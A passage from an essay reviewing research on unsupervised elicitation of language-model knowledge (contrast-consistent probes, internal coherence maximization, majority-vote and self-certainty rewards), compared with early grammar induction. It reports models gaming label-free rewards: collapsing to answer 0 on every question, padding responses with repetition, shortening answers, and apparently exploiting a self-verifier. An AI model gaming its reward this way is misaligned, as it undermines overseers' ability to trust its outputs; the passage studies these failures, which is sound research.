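
Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The accuracy of CCS, PCA and a clustering method on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results across 50 random starting points, but a substantial number of its probes identified the added word 100% of the time.

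To do this, a probe has to treat "positive" followed by "Banana" and "negative" followed by "Shed" the same way, and treat the other two combinations the opposite way. The first theorem constructs this kind of probe, so ordinary training of a linear probe can find some of these wrong solutions.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may be detecting whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match, rather than her opinion. A model trained to follow instructions was more resistant, but it showed the same pattern when Alice repeated her view several times. Probes trained on labels worked well in all the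 experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

In another experiment, the prompt included no opinion about the question being asked. Its examples showed Alice identifying the topics of short texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly stayed accurate. This failure is closer to the ones people would worry about in practice, because someone who checked only the other topics would have thought the probe worked.

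These are constructed cases, and when the task was to identify a text's topic, the right answer remained more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the inserted words "Banana" or "Shed". PCA and clustering still did well on that task. Farquhar and colleagues also reported results from every random start, whereas the original method keeps only the probe with the lowest loss. Doing so might have improved the results, although the theorems give no reason to expect this.

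Roger (2023), in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, examined the loss. A probe that ignores its input and always answers 0.4 has a loss of (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.20. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that, yet their accuracy stayed high. The probes had overfitted badly and often rated both texts in a pair as true or both as false, but they usually gave the true text a higher probability. Roger also trained a series of probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found at least 20 with similar accuracy. Even untrained random probes reached about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation reverses all the answers of a probe with less than 50% accuracy.

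All this suggests that the loss contributed little to CCS's success. CCS and PCA agree more often than two independent methods with their accuracies would, even though PCA makes no use of consistency. Most of CCS's success seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalization, which are human choices about what to remove from the data. Klein and Manning similarly replaced words with part-of-speech tags, so that their model could no longer link "congress" to "bill". But removing one distraction may leave another. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that after CCS's normalization removes the most salient difference within each pair, the second most salient need not be knowledge.

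There is also evidence that truth is often salient enough for unsupervised probes to find. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. In the middle layers, even probes trained without labels generalized from prompts where the model was truthful to prompts where it was not, and from easy questions to harder ones.

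### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced a more ambitious method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025). ICM labels a whole set of examples and then trains or prompts the model with those labels. The full paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which they revised in January 2026, defines the score of a labelled set D as

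U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels, based on the probability the model gives each label when shown all the other examples with their labels. I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other under simple constraints, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct. The weight α is usually 50.

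Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search builds one up step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. If U rises, the search keeps the new label. If U falls, it may still keep the label, but this is less likely when the fall is larger or the search is further along. Accepting some falls lets the search escape from poor solutions early on. Wen and colleagues found that it still often got stuck in poor solutions when every example started with a random label, as EM had from bad starting points.

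Mutual predictability alone would reward giving every claim the same label. Suppose there are 50 pairs of chatbot responses and two claims about each pair, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", which makes 100 labels. If every label is "true", the model might predict each one from the other 99 with a probability of 0.99, so P(D) is 100 × log 0.99, or about −1. With correct labels, the model has to judge the responses, and if it gives each label a probability of 0.8, P(D) is about −22. With random labels and probabilities of 0.5, P(D) is about −69.

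The uniform labels contradict each other in all 50 pairs, and the formula counts each contradiction twice, so I(D) is 100. With α = 50, U is about −150 for the uniform labels and −1,116 for the correct ones. The uniform labels still score higher because the penalty is much too small in this example, which may be why the search repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the score. Wen and colleagues report that maximizing U without these repairs left many inconsistencies. When they removed the consistency requirement, the search almost always ended with uniform labels on a chatbot dataset, but rarely did on questions about common misconceptions.

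EM similarly favored regular hidden structure in Liang and Klein's runs. Likelihood was the safer score in one respect, because the trees had to help predict the words. ICM's labels only have to help predict each other, and giving every example the same label makes them perfectly predictable without providing any information about the examples.

ICM improves on CCS in another respect by excluding arbitrary features. A labelling based on whether each question has an even number of letters has a perfect CCS loss, but a language model would probably not pick up the pattern from examples, so its mutual predictability would be close to that of random labels. Wen and colleagues present this as their answer to the problem Farquhar's group found. ICM could still choose labels for a coherent but unintended concept, such as which political side a statement favours, if the model can recognize that concept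 at least as easily as the intended one.

### Labels as good as gold

ICM did remarkably well on standard tests. The table gives accuracies for Llama models on four tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

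| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Author gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |
| Gold labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| Crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| Majority of ten GPT-4o answers | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| CCS probe, for comparison | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | – |

The gender task matters most for supervision beyond human ability, because people are bad at it. Five annotators reached only 60% on 100 test pairs, so human labels would have been poor training data. ICM reached about 80% with the same model and no human labels. We would not expect this result if label-free scores generally selected the wrong structure.

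Wen and colleagues at first suspected the results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on files with the gold labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also compared ICM's labels with gold labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did substantially better with ICM's labels, perhaps because ICM's errors fit the model's own understanding of the task. This is useful as long as that understanding is close to the intended one.

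They then used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched a counterpart trained with production-quality human labels, as scored by a separate reward model that Anthropic uses in production. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. However, the ICM reward model itself was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. Still, likelihood-trained parsers would have been harder to dismiss in the 1990s if they had come this close to parsers trained on treebanks.

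Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM did no better than guessing. They imagined somebody who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. They attribute the failure to the concept not being salient to the model. The simpler explanation is that nothing in the task reveals the preference, so no method without labels could have succeeded. A user with an unusual standard can expect coherent labels that reflect a more ordinary one, and U would not show the mismatch.

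### How much the benchmarks demanded

Matching the results of gold labels is less impressive if much cruder methods come close. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one, they showed the model a few examples with random labels, which recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and showing it many examples with gold labels. (If the model scores 50% when asked directly and 70% with gold labels, a score of 60% recovers half the gap.) On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of the result with gold labels. Evidently, examples help by showing the model what kind of task it faces, even when their labels are random.

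Shrivastava and colleagues then used the model's own predictions as examples for another round of predictions, a procedure called bootstrapping, and made the labels consistent between rounds. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap without ICM's score or its elaborate search. Parsing researchers use right-branching trees as a baseline. ICM needs a baseline too, because its results mean little unless we know how well random labels would have done.

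Shrivastava and colleagues also found that gold labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA results, although the method was supposed to use none. The dataset has several answers to each question, and the consistency rule requires answers with the same gold label to get the same predicted label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule requires these to be labeled all true or all false, so if the model correctly labels one of them false, the others are labeled correctly too. Shrivastava and colleagues still used the rule in their own experiments to keep the results comparable.

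The parity also depended on small training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. Some of them collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that training on more gold labels teaches the model something new, which elicitation by definition does not do.

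Researchers who tried to reproduce ICM with the published code saw accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75%, then fall to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, accuracy reached about 65% and declined to about 60%. Without gold labels, a researcher would not have known when to stop the search. They had confirmed their settings with Wen's team, and other researchers told them of similar trouble.

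The Alpaca run looks like the second of Elworthy's three patterns for taggers, in which accuracy peaks after a few iterations and then declines. But it may not have been divergence in the strict sense, because Shrivastava and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the labels and not the score U, and the search sometimes accepts a label that lowers U. If U fell along with accuracy, the problem was the search, but if U kept rising, the problem was the objective, as in Liang and Klein's runs from treebank grammars.

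### Harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which the same group published in February 2026, describes datasets that lack some conveniences of the usual benchmarks. The methods include CCS, PCA, bootstrapping (used in place of ICM, which takes more compute) and easy-to-hard probes, which learn from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

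The first group of tests adds a distracting feature. The model has to pick between a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. In one version, the prompt attributes one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues attribute these differences to salience, arguing that who agrees with an answer affects a language model more than the answer's punctuation does.

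Other tests use features that occur naturally. For a collection of political statements, the question in the prompt was either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. The methods' labels matched the political labels when the question was about politics, but even when it was about facts, every method except one kind of ensemble produced labels that matched the political ones better than the factual ones. With comments from news sites, all the methods except bootstrapping detected toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the question was about explicitness.

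Easy-to-hard probes had this problem too, even though people had labelled their training data. It can arise with labelled data whenever the labels don't distinguish the intended feature from a more prominent one. For example, labels about the sizes of numbers presumably don't make that distinction when the real task is about politics.

Unbalanced data should also cause trouble. If every solution in the training set is correct, then a text is true exactly when it ends in "True", so normalization would remove the information about truth along with the information about the ending. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse in this case. By the same reasoning they should also fail when every solution is incorrect, but they did as well as on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. Grammar induction research offers no close parallel to this result.

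The last challenge concerns questions that have no right answer. The dataset mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Ideally a method would give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the opinions scores in the middle. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues compute what share of the variance in a half-and-half mixture comes from variation among the maths scores:

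relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(mixture)

The figure is 50% if maths and politics have the same distribution of scores, and it approaches 100% if all the opinions have scores near the maths average. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the probes failed by learning to separate maths from politics instead, which is a valid solution for a method that looks for a direction that splits the data into two groups.

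A parser has a similar problem when linguists disagree about a construction, since it has to output some tree. But this lowers its accuracy by only a few points, whereas a label-free method that labels political opinions as correct with high confidence could train a model to express them.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. The first combined up to 256 probes, on the theory that at least some would have found the right feature. In the version without labels, they added probes one at a time and reversed the answers of any probe that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half the examples. The second incorporated easy-to-hard training, either by adding the loss on labelled easy questions to the CCS loss or by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions. An ensemble of PCA probes avoided the political distraction in the factual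 task, but ensembles did not avoid the toxicity distraction in the news comments. The clustering version of normalization that Laurito's group proposed did not appreciably improve results when the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

Both remedies have precedents in grammar induction. Jin and colleagues combined the parses of ten runs and did slightly better than with the best single run. But their runs produced imperfect versions of roughly the same parser, and voting works less well when most of the runs have found the same wrong feature. Easy labelled questions resemble the treebanks in other languages that Jin and Schuler used to choose their criterion. That criterion helped on average but failed badly in Slovenian.

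### Which part of the cause carries over

Approximation error was the main problem for the parsers of the 1990s, because their models were too crude for real language. CCS seems to have a different problem, which is that its loss did not select the better direction available. A probe trained on labels scored 83.7% with the same activations. Pereira and Schabes had found the same problem in their grammars, where brackets led to good parses with almost no change in likelihood. Premise 3 therefore holds for CCS in its general form, that the score does not fully determine the answers, but richer models would not fix this.

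This is less clear for ICM. A direct test, like Liang and Klein's, would be to give every example its gold label, continue the search, and see whether U rises while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues started some searches from gold labels, but only for the initial examples. The results were similar to those from random labels, and even entirely wrong initial labels lowered accuracy only moderately. This suggests that the search doesn't depend heavily on its initial labels, but it doesn't show whether the correct labels have the highest score.

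Salience explains both the successes and the failures, but the explanation is weaker than it looks, because researchers mostly infer that a feature is salient from the fact that a method found it. De Marcken, by contrast, could measure the mutual information between "walking" and "on", and so predict which words a simple grammar would group together before anyone trained it. Farquhar and colleagues have some independent evidence, since their plots show the activations clustering by Alice's opinion, but they could draw those plots only because they knew Alice's opinion in each case. On a task that nobody can grade, researchers could check only for the distractions they had thought of.

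A search for consistent labels could find what people believe instead of what is true. Representing the beliefs of various groups helps a model predict human writing, and Farquhar and colleagues expect such beliefs to satisfy any consistency property that knowledge satisfies. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their techniques may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. Most benchmarks can't test this, because their gold labels come from people. TruthfulQA can to some extent, because it consists of questions that many people get wrong. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA would be strong evidence that the method finds truth rather than popular belief, but the consistency rule used there depended on the gold labels.

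## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Consistency methods choose labels for a set of questions before training. Other label-free methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more probable. If the correct answers are known, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers without known answers have calculated the reward from the model's own outputs.

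These methods allow a better test of premise 3 than ICM did. The published curves for ICM don't show whether its score was still rising when its labels got worse during a search. In reinforcement learning, researchers have recorded both reward and accuracy over long runs, as Pereira and Schabes did for their grammars.

### Three rewards that need no known answers

A majority-vote reward is 1 for a sampled answer that matches the model's most frequent answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, show how this can go wrong with a problem asking for the whole number from 0 to 17 that differs from −11213141 by a multiple of 18. The correct answer is 13, but the model most often answered 4, so it received a reward of 1 for answering 4 and 0 for answering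 13.

Other rewards measure the model's confidence as it writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a probability for everything in its vocabulary. An entropy reward is higher when these distributions have low entropy, meaning that the model is nearly certain of the next token:

r = −(1/T) Σₜ H(πₜ)

A self-certainty reward is higher when the distributions are far from uniform:

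r = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response, πₜ is the distribution for token t, H is entropy, U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 and the self-certainty is 0.51. If it gives them 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 and the self-certainty is 0. Both rewards are higher in the first case, whichever token is correct.

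All three rewards can improve a model. Huang and colleagues trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, with each one. Its average accuracy over six maths benchmarks rose from 33.2% to 34.8% with self-certainty, 35.7% with entropy and 38.1% with majority votes, compared with 38.3% with true answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* collects six comparisons from earlier papers in which models trained on majority votes for problems outside the test set. These models improved between about 55% and 100% as much as models trained on true answers.

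### How the majority answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority-vote reward does to the answers to one question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They start from a standard objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the current one. The best new model multiplies the probability of each response y by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

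π′(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the rescaling constant. With majority votes, r is 1 for responses that end in the majority answer, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling, and the other responses keep theirs. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Full optimization at each step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, this factor is about 2.72. If the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40, the first step raises its odds from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 0.64. The next two steps raise the probability to 0.83 and then 0.93.

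The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If it is right, a single sample from the model is now correct 93% of the time instead of 40%. If it is wrong and the correct answer started with a probability of 0.30, that probability falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03 over the same three rounds.

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if that answer stays the majority throughout and every update makes it more probable by a non-negligible amount. They call the effect sharpening, because training exaggerates preferences the model already had. They sketch a similar argument for the entropy and probability rewards, though self-certainty needs separate treatment.

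The calculation idealizes training, which in practice takes a small step in each round instead of optimizing fully. Most of the runs in the paper also have no penalty term, so no particular value of β describes them. Still, the prediction held when He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, with 1,024 sampled answers per step. On four problems, the majority answer's share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. They also came close to full optimization on a larger set of problems by making 1,024 updates with the votes from a single round of sampling. The reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero.

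### Rise, then fall

In the main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 maths problems. One run used true answers and the other used majority votes. At first the majority-vote run did at least as well as the other on the competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This is the kind of divergence that premise 1 describes, and the accuracy curve resembles the early peak that Elworthy found in some taggers.

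Training starts well partly because many rewards are right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem. Three agree on a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other four are wrong in four different ways. Those four correctly earn nothing, so half of the eight rewards are right. If the model later gives the same wrong answer all eight times, all eight rewards are wrong.

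Tuning the training settings changed when the model collapsed but seldom prevented it. He and colleagues varied the number of sampled answers, the randomness of the sampling, the number of problems per update and the penalty for moving away from the original model, for five different rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With majority votes, runs that sampled 32 answers per problem collapsed within 180 steps, and runs that sampled 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the majority answer faster. A small penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The time to collapse also varied with the model and its size, and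 He and colleagues propose using it to judge which models are worth training further.

Self-certainty was a partial exception. It stayed stable however many answers the researchers sampled, but it also improved the model very little.

The rewards failed in different ways. One of the five was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003, so short responses get a much higher reward, and the model's responses shrank. The entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes the advantage of short responses but favors repetition, because a model that is repeating itself is almost certain of the next token. The model learned to fill its responses with repeated text. As with EM in Liang and Klein's runs, training increased predictability in a way that had little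 to do with correctness.

He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. They repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did. When the training set was 40 competition problems that were also the test questions, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

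He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorize answers to 32 problems with small local changes, whereas a larger set changes its general behaviour. The training algorithm may also contribute to the difference. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so a question produces no further change once all its answers agree. When the model's answers agree on each of the 32 problems, it has almost nothing left to learn from, even if some of those answers are wrong. With 16,384 problems, 600 steps are little more than one pass, so the model keeps meeting questions on which its answers still differ.

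### One answer to every question

The clearest failure is in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, where Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model's accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it gave 0 as its final answer to every question. All its sampled answers agreed, so each earned the full reward.

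Rahman and colleagues print two of these responses. In the first, the model correctly works out that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be added to 100 grams of water to get a solution of a certain concentration, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the second, it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. The model could still solve both problems, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

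A model that always answers 0 gets the maximum majority-vote reward of 1, since the reward doesn't require the answer to depend on the question. If a model instead answers correctly 80% of the time and scatters its mistakes over many different wrong answers, its average reward is only 0.8. Labeling every example "true" exploits the same weakness in ICM's score.

The sharpening theorem does not predict this outcome. It predicts that each question's initial majority answer takes over, and 0 can hardly have been the most common answer to every science question before training. The condition that the majority answer stays the same must therefore have failed for some questions. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that makes 0 more likely on one question can make it more likely on others.

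How common such failures are depends on the model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, rewarding majority votes worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried, a worse result than He and colleagues got with the same kind of reward. The two groups used different models and training settings, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

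### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

A model can also provide its own reward by checking its work. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single calculation.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. For self-verification, the model wrote a solution and then judged it using a prompt that listed the puzzle's rules. Both models reached higher accuracy this way than with an entropy reward. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less reliable, which He and colleagues interpret as an attempt to exploit the verifier. The verdicts then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising throughout.

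Self-verification therefore outlasted the entropy reward, but He and colleagues did not compare it with majority votes, which had held up better than entropy in their earlier experiments. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two verification prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. The checking here is arithmetic, which a short program could do without error. An essay or a research plan can't be checked this way, and a model that is wrong about a plan may well be wrong when it checks the plan.

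### When wrong votes cancel

He and colleagues report that training on majority votes can make a model more accurate than a vote among its original answers, which sharpening alone could not do. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, without the answers. Before training, the majority of 1,024 sampled answers was correct on 50.8% of the problems. After training, single answers were correct 68.1% of the time. In another experiment, they trained the model on 32 problems for which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answers were wrong on all 32, but the model had improved on other competition problems.

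Wilson and two colleagues offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes from many questions and applies the total to parameters that all the questions share. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and it matters only if the wrong votes in a batch push the model in the same direction.

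As a simplified example, suppose 100 questions each push the model one unit forward, and wrong votes on 30 of them also push it one unit sideways. If all 30 push the same way, the model moves 30 units sideways for every 100 forward. If they push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and the total sideways movement is typically about √30, or 5.5 units. With 10,000 questions and 3,000 wrong votes, the sideways movement is still 30% of the forward movement when the wrong votes all push the same way, but only about half a percent when their directions are unrelated.

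To make this precise, the paper splits the majority-vote update into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − s) · G_true + M

G_true is the update that true answers would have produced from the same responses. The shrinkage, s, is the fraction of that update lost to majority voting, and the misdirection, M, is at right angles to G_true. Misdirection changes where the model is heading, while shrinkage only slows training, much like a lower learning rate. The paper proves that misdirection becomes negligible in large batches if the errors are unrelated from question to question, no matter how many errors there are. If the errors share a direction, some misdirection remains at any batch size.

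The researchers then measured these directions on five models. For each model, they split the questions into two halves and computed the cosine between the updates from the two halves. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two updates from true answers differ considerably because they come from different questions, so their cosine is the highest that majority voting could be expected to reach.

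| Model | True answers compared with true answers | Majority votes compared with true answers | Estimated cosine for very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column corrects for the limited number of questions, and sampling error can push it slightly above 1. On all five models, training on majority votes would on average move the model in the same direction as training on true answers. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update was still expected to raise the probability of the correct answer on 82% of those questions.

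The researchers also tested the effect of the pattern of errors separately from their number. They took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with true rewards and flipped some of the rewards, giving 0 to some correct responses and 1 to some wrong ones. In one version they chose the flips at random. In the other they used the same rule for every question, flipping the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones.

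| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine after random flips | Cosine after flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Random flips did not change the direction of the update. With 30% of the rewards flipped, a correct response gets 0.7 on average and a wrong one gets 0.3. The gap between them is 0.4 instead of 1, so the expected update is 40% as long. The length rule, however, taught the model to prefer short responses on every question, and with 30% of the rewards flipped, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

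This test measured the direction of one update and involved no training, but training runs by Rahman and colleagues support its result. They replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each question, so the errors differed from question to question. In most settings, replacing 30% of the answers left accuracy close to that from training on true answers. Qwen models tolerated replacement of up to 70% on maths and science, though Llama models got worse at 50%.

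*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains the rise better than the fall. Its training runs lasted only 26 steps and used only Qwen3-4B-Base, and even in those runs, training on true answers worked better. After 20 steps, majority votes among 64 samples were correct on 77.2% of a standard set of maths problems, up from 74.7%, while the model trained on true answers reached 84.5%. The errors also pointed in slightly similar directions from one step to the next. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the updates from true answers. They accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would, which could matter a good deal over several hundred steps.

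The main comparison also leaves out questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because true answers produce no update there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of the 256 questions. Putting them back left the estimated cosine for very large batches close to 1, but raised the misdirection in the actual batch from 43% to 75% of the length of the true update. Training on problems that are mostly too hard for the model would presumably include many more such questions.

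It is also unclear how the account fits with the stability of training on small sets. Wilson's group expects trouble when a model meets the same questions repeatedly, because the same errors can then accumulate. But the runs on 32 problems went through them 600 times without collapsing. If unanimous questions stop contributing to the updates, as suggested above, the updates may stop before the errors accumulate.

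The all-zero model fits the account well, since answering 0 is the same error on every question. The wrong votes were plausibly unrelated at first and mostly cancelled out, until a small preference shared across many questions grew large enough to dominate. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured the direction of the errors during such a collapse.

### Errors that recur in every sentence

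EM could similarly average out mistakes, because it pools the counts from all the sentences before it changes any rule probability. If a parser's errors were unrelated from sentence to sentence, the correct counts would outweigh them in a large corpus.

But the errors that hurt these parsers recurred throughout the corpus. The DMV often made determiners the heads of their nouns, and every noun phrase with a determiner pushed the same few probabilities toward that analysis. In the artificial language described earlier, more text therefore only strengthened the preference for the wrong heads. Similarly, a larger batch cannot remove errors that all push the update in the same direction.

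The parsers' design made this almost unavoidable, since a DMV given only tags repeats any mistake in every sentence with the same tags. A language model can make isolated mistakes far more easily. Whatever led a model to answer 4 instead of 13 in the remainder problem probably has little effect on how it calculates the mass of sucrose in a solution.

Premise 3 therefore holds for the objective, because agreement can reach its maximum whatever the answers are. But on maths problems the errors in the majority votes varied enough that short training still worked, whereas training on likelihood seldom worked for parsers. The comparison with grammar induction should be closer where a model's mistakes follow a pattern. Wilson's group expects majority votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and a tendency to tell people what they want to hear would also affect many answers in the same way.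 Both are more worrying in an AI adviser than scattered arithmetic errors. To find out whether the errors on a particular task share a direction, researchers have to compare the majority-vote update with the update from true answers, which requires gold labels.

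## Human input that remains in label-free training

The second half of premise 4 is that some of the useful human knowledge is missing on tasks beyond human ability. Whether this is true for language models depends on what people still supply when they train them without labels. They supply a good deal. As in grammar induction, some of it is general knowledge about the task, and some requires knowing the right answers.

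### Pretraining, prompts and data

The largest human contribution to label-free training is the writing the model learned from before that training started. ICM normally uses a pretrained model that has had no further training on demonstrations or preferences, so when ICM labels a maths solution as wrong, it relies on what the model learned from that writing.

A person still has to describe the task. For the reward model behind their Claude-based assistant, Wen and colleagues built 5,000 comparisons around the sentence "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The sentence contains no labels, but it specifies which of the model's concepts to apply. In the experiment with poems about the sun, the description left out the preference that mattered, and ICM did no better than guessing.

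The wording of the prompt matters too. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA. One asked whether an answer was true or false. Another added instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, and the third presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith. Unsupervised probes on Chinchilla were more accurate with the two longer prompts, but the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers. They found no principled reason to prefer any of the three in advance.

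Some faults in a prompt are visible without labels. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that ICM's prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as the start of the next word, so after a stray space they predict a number instead of a word. Given "The capital of France is" followed by an extra space, the model continued with "1300KM from Spain". Anyone could have spotted the problem by reading these predictions, even without knowing the task.

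People also choose the data. For CCS they design the contrast pairs, which requires only knowing that "Yes" and "No" are opposite answers. Other choices depend on labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* filtered the maths dataset so that every question had one correct and one incorrect solution, which is possible only when the answers are known.

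### How a consistency rule leaked labels

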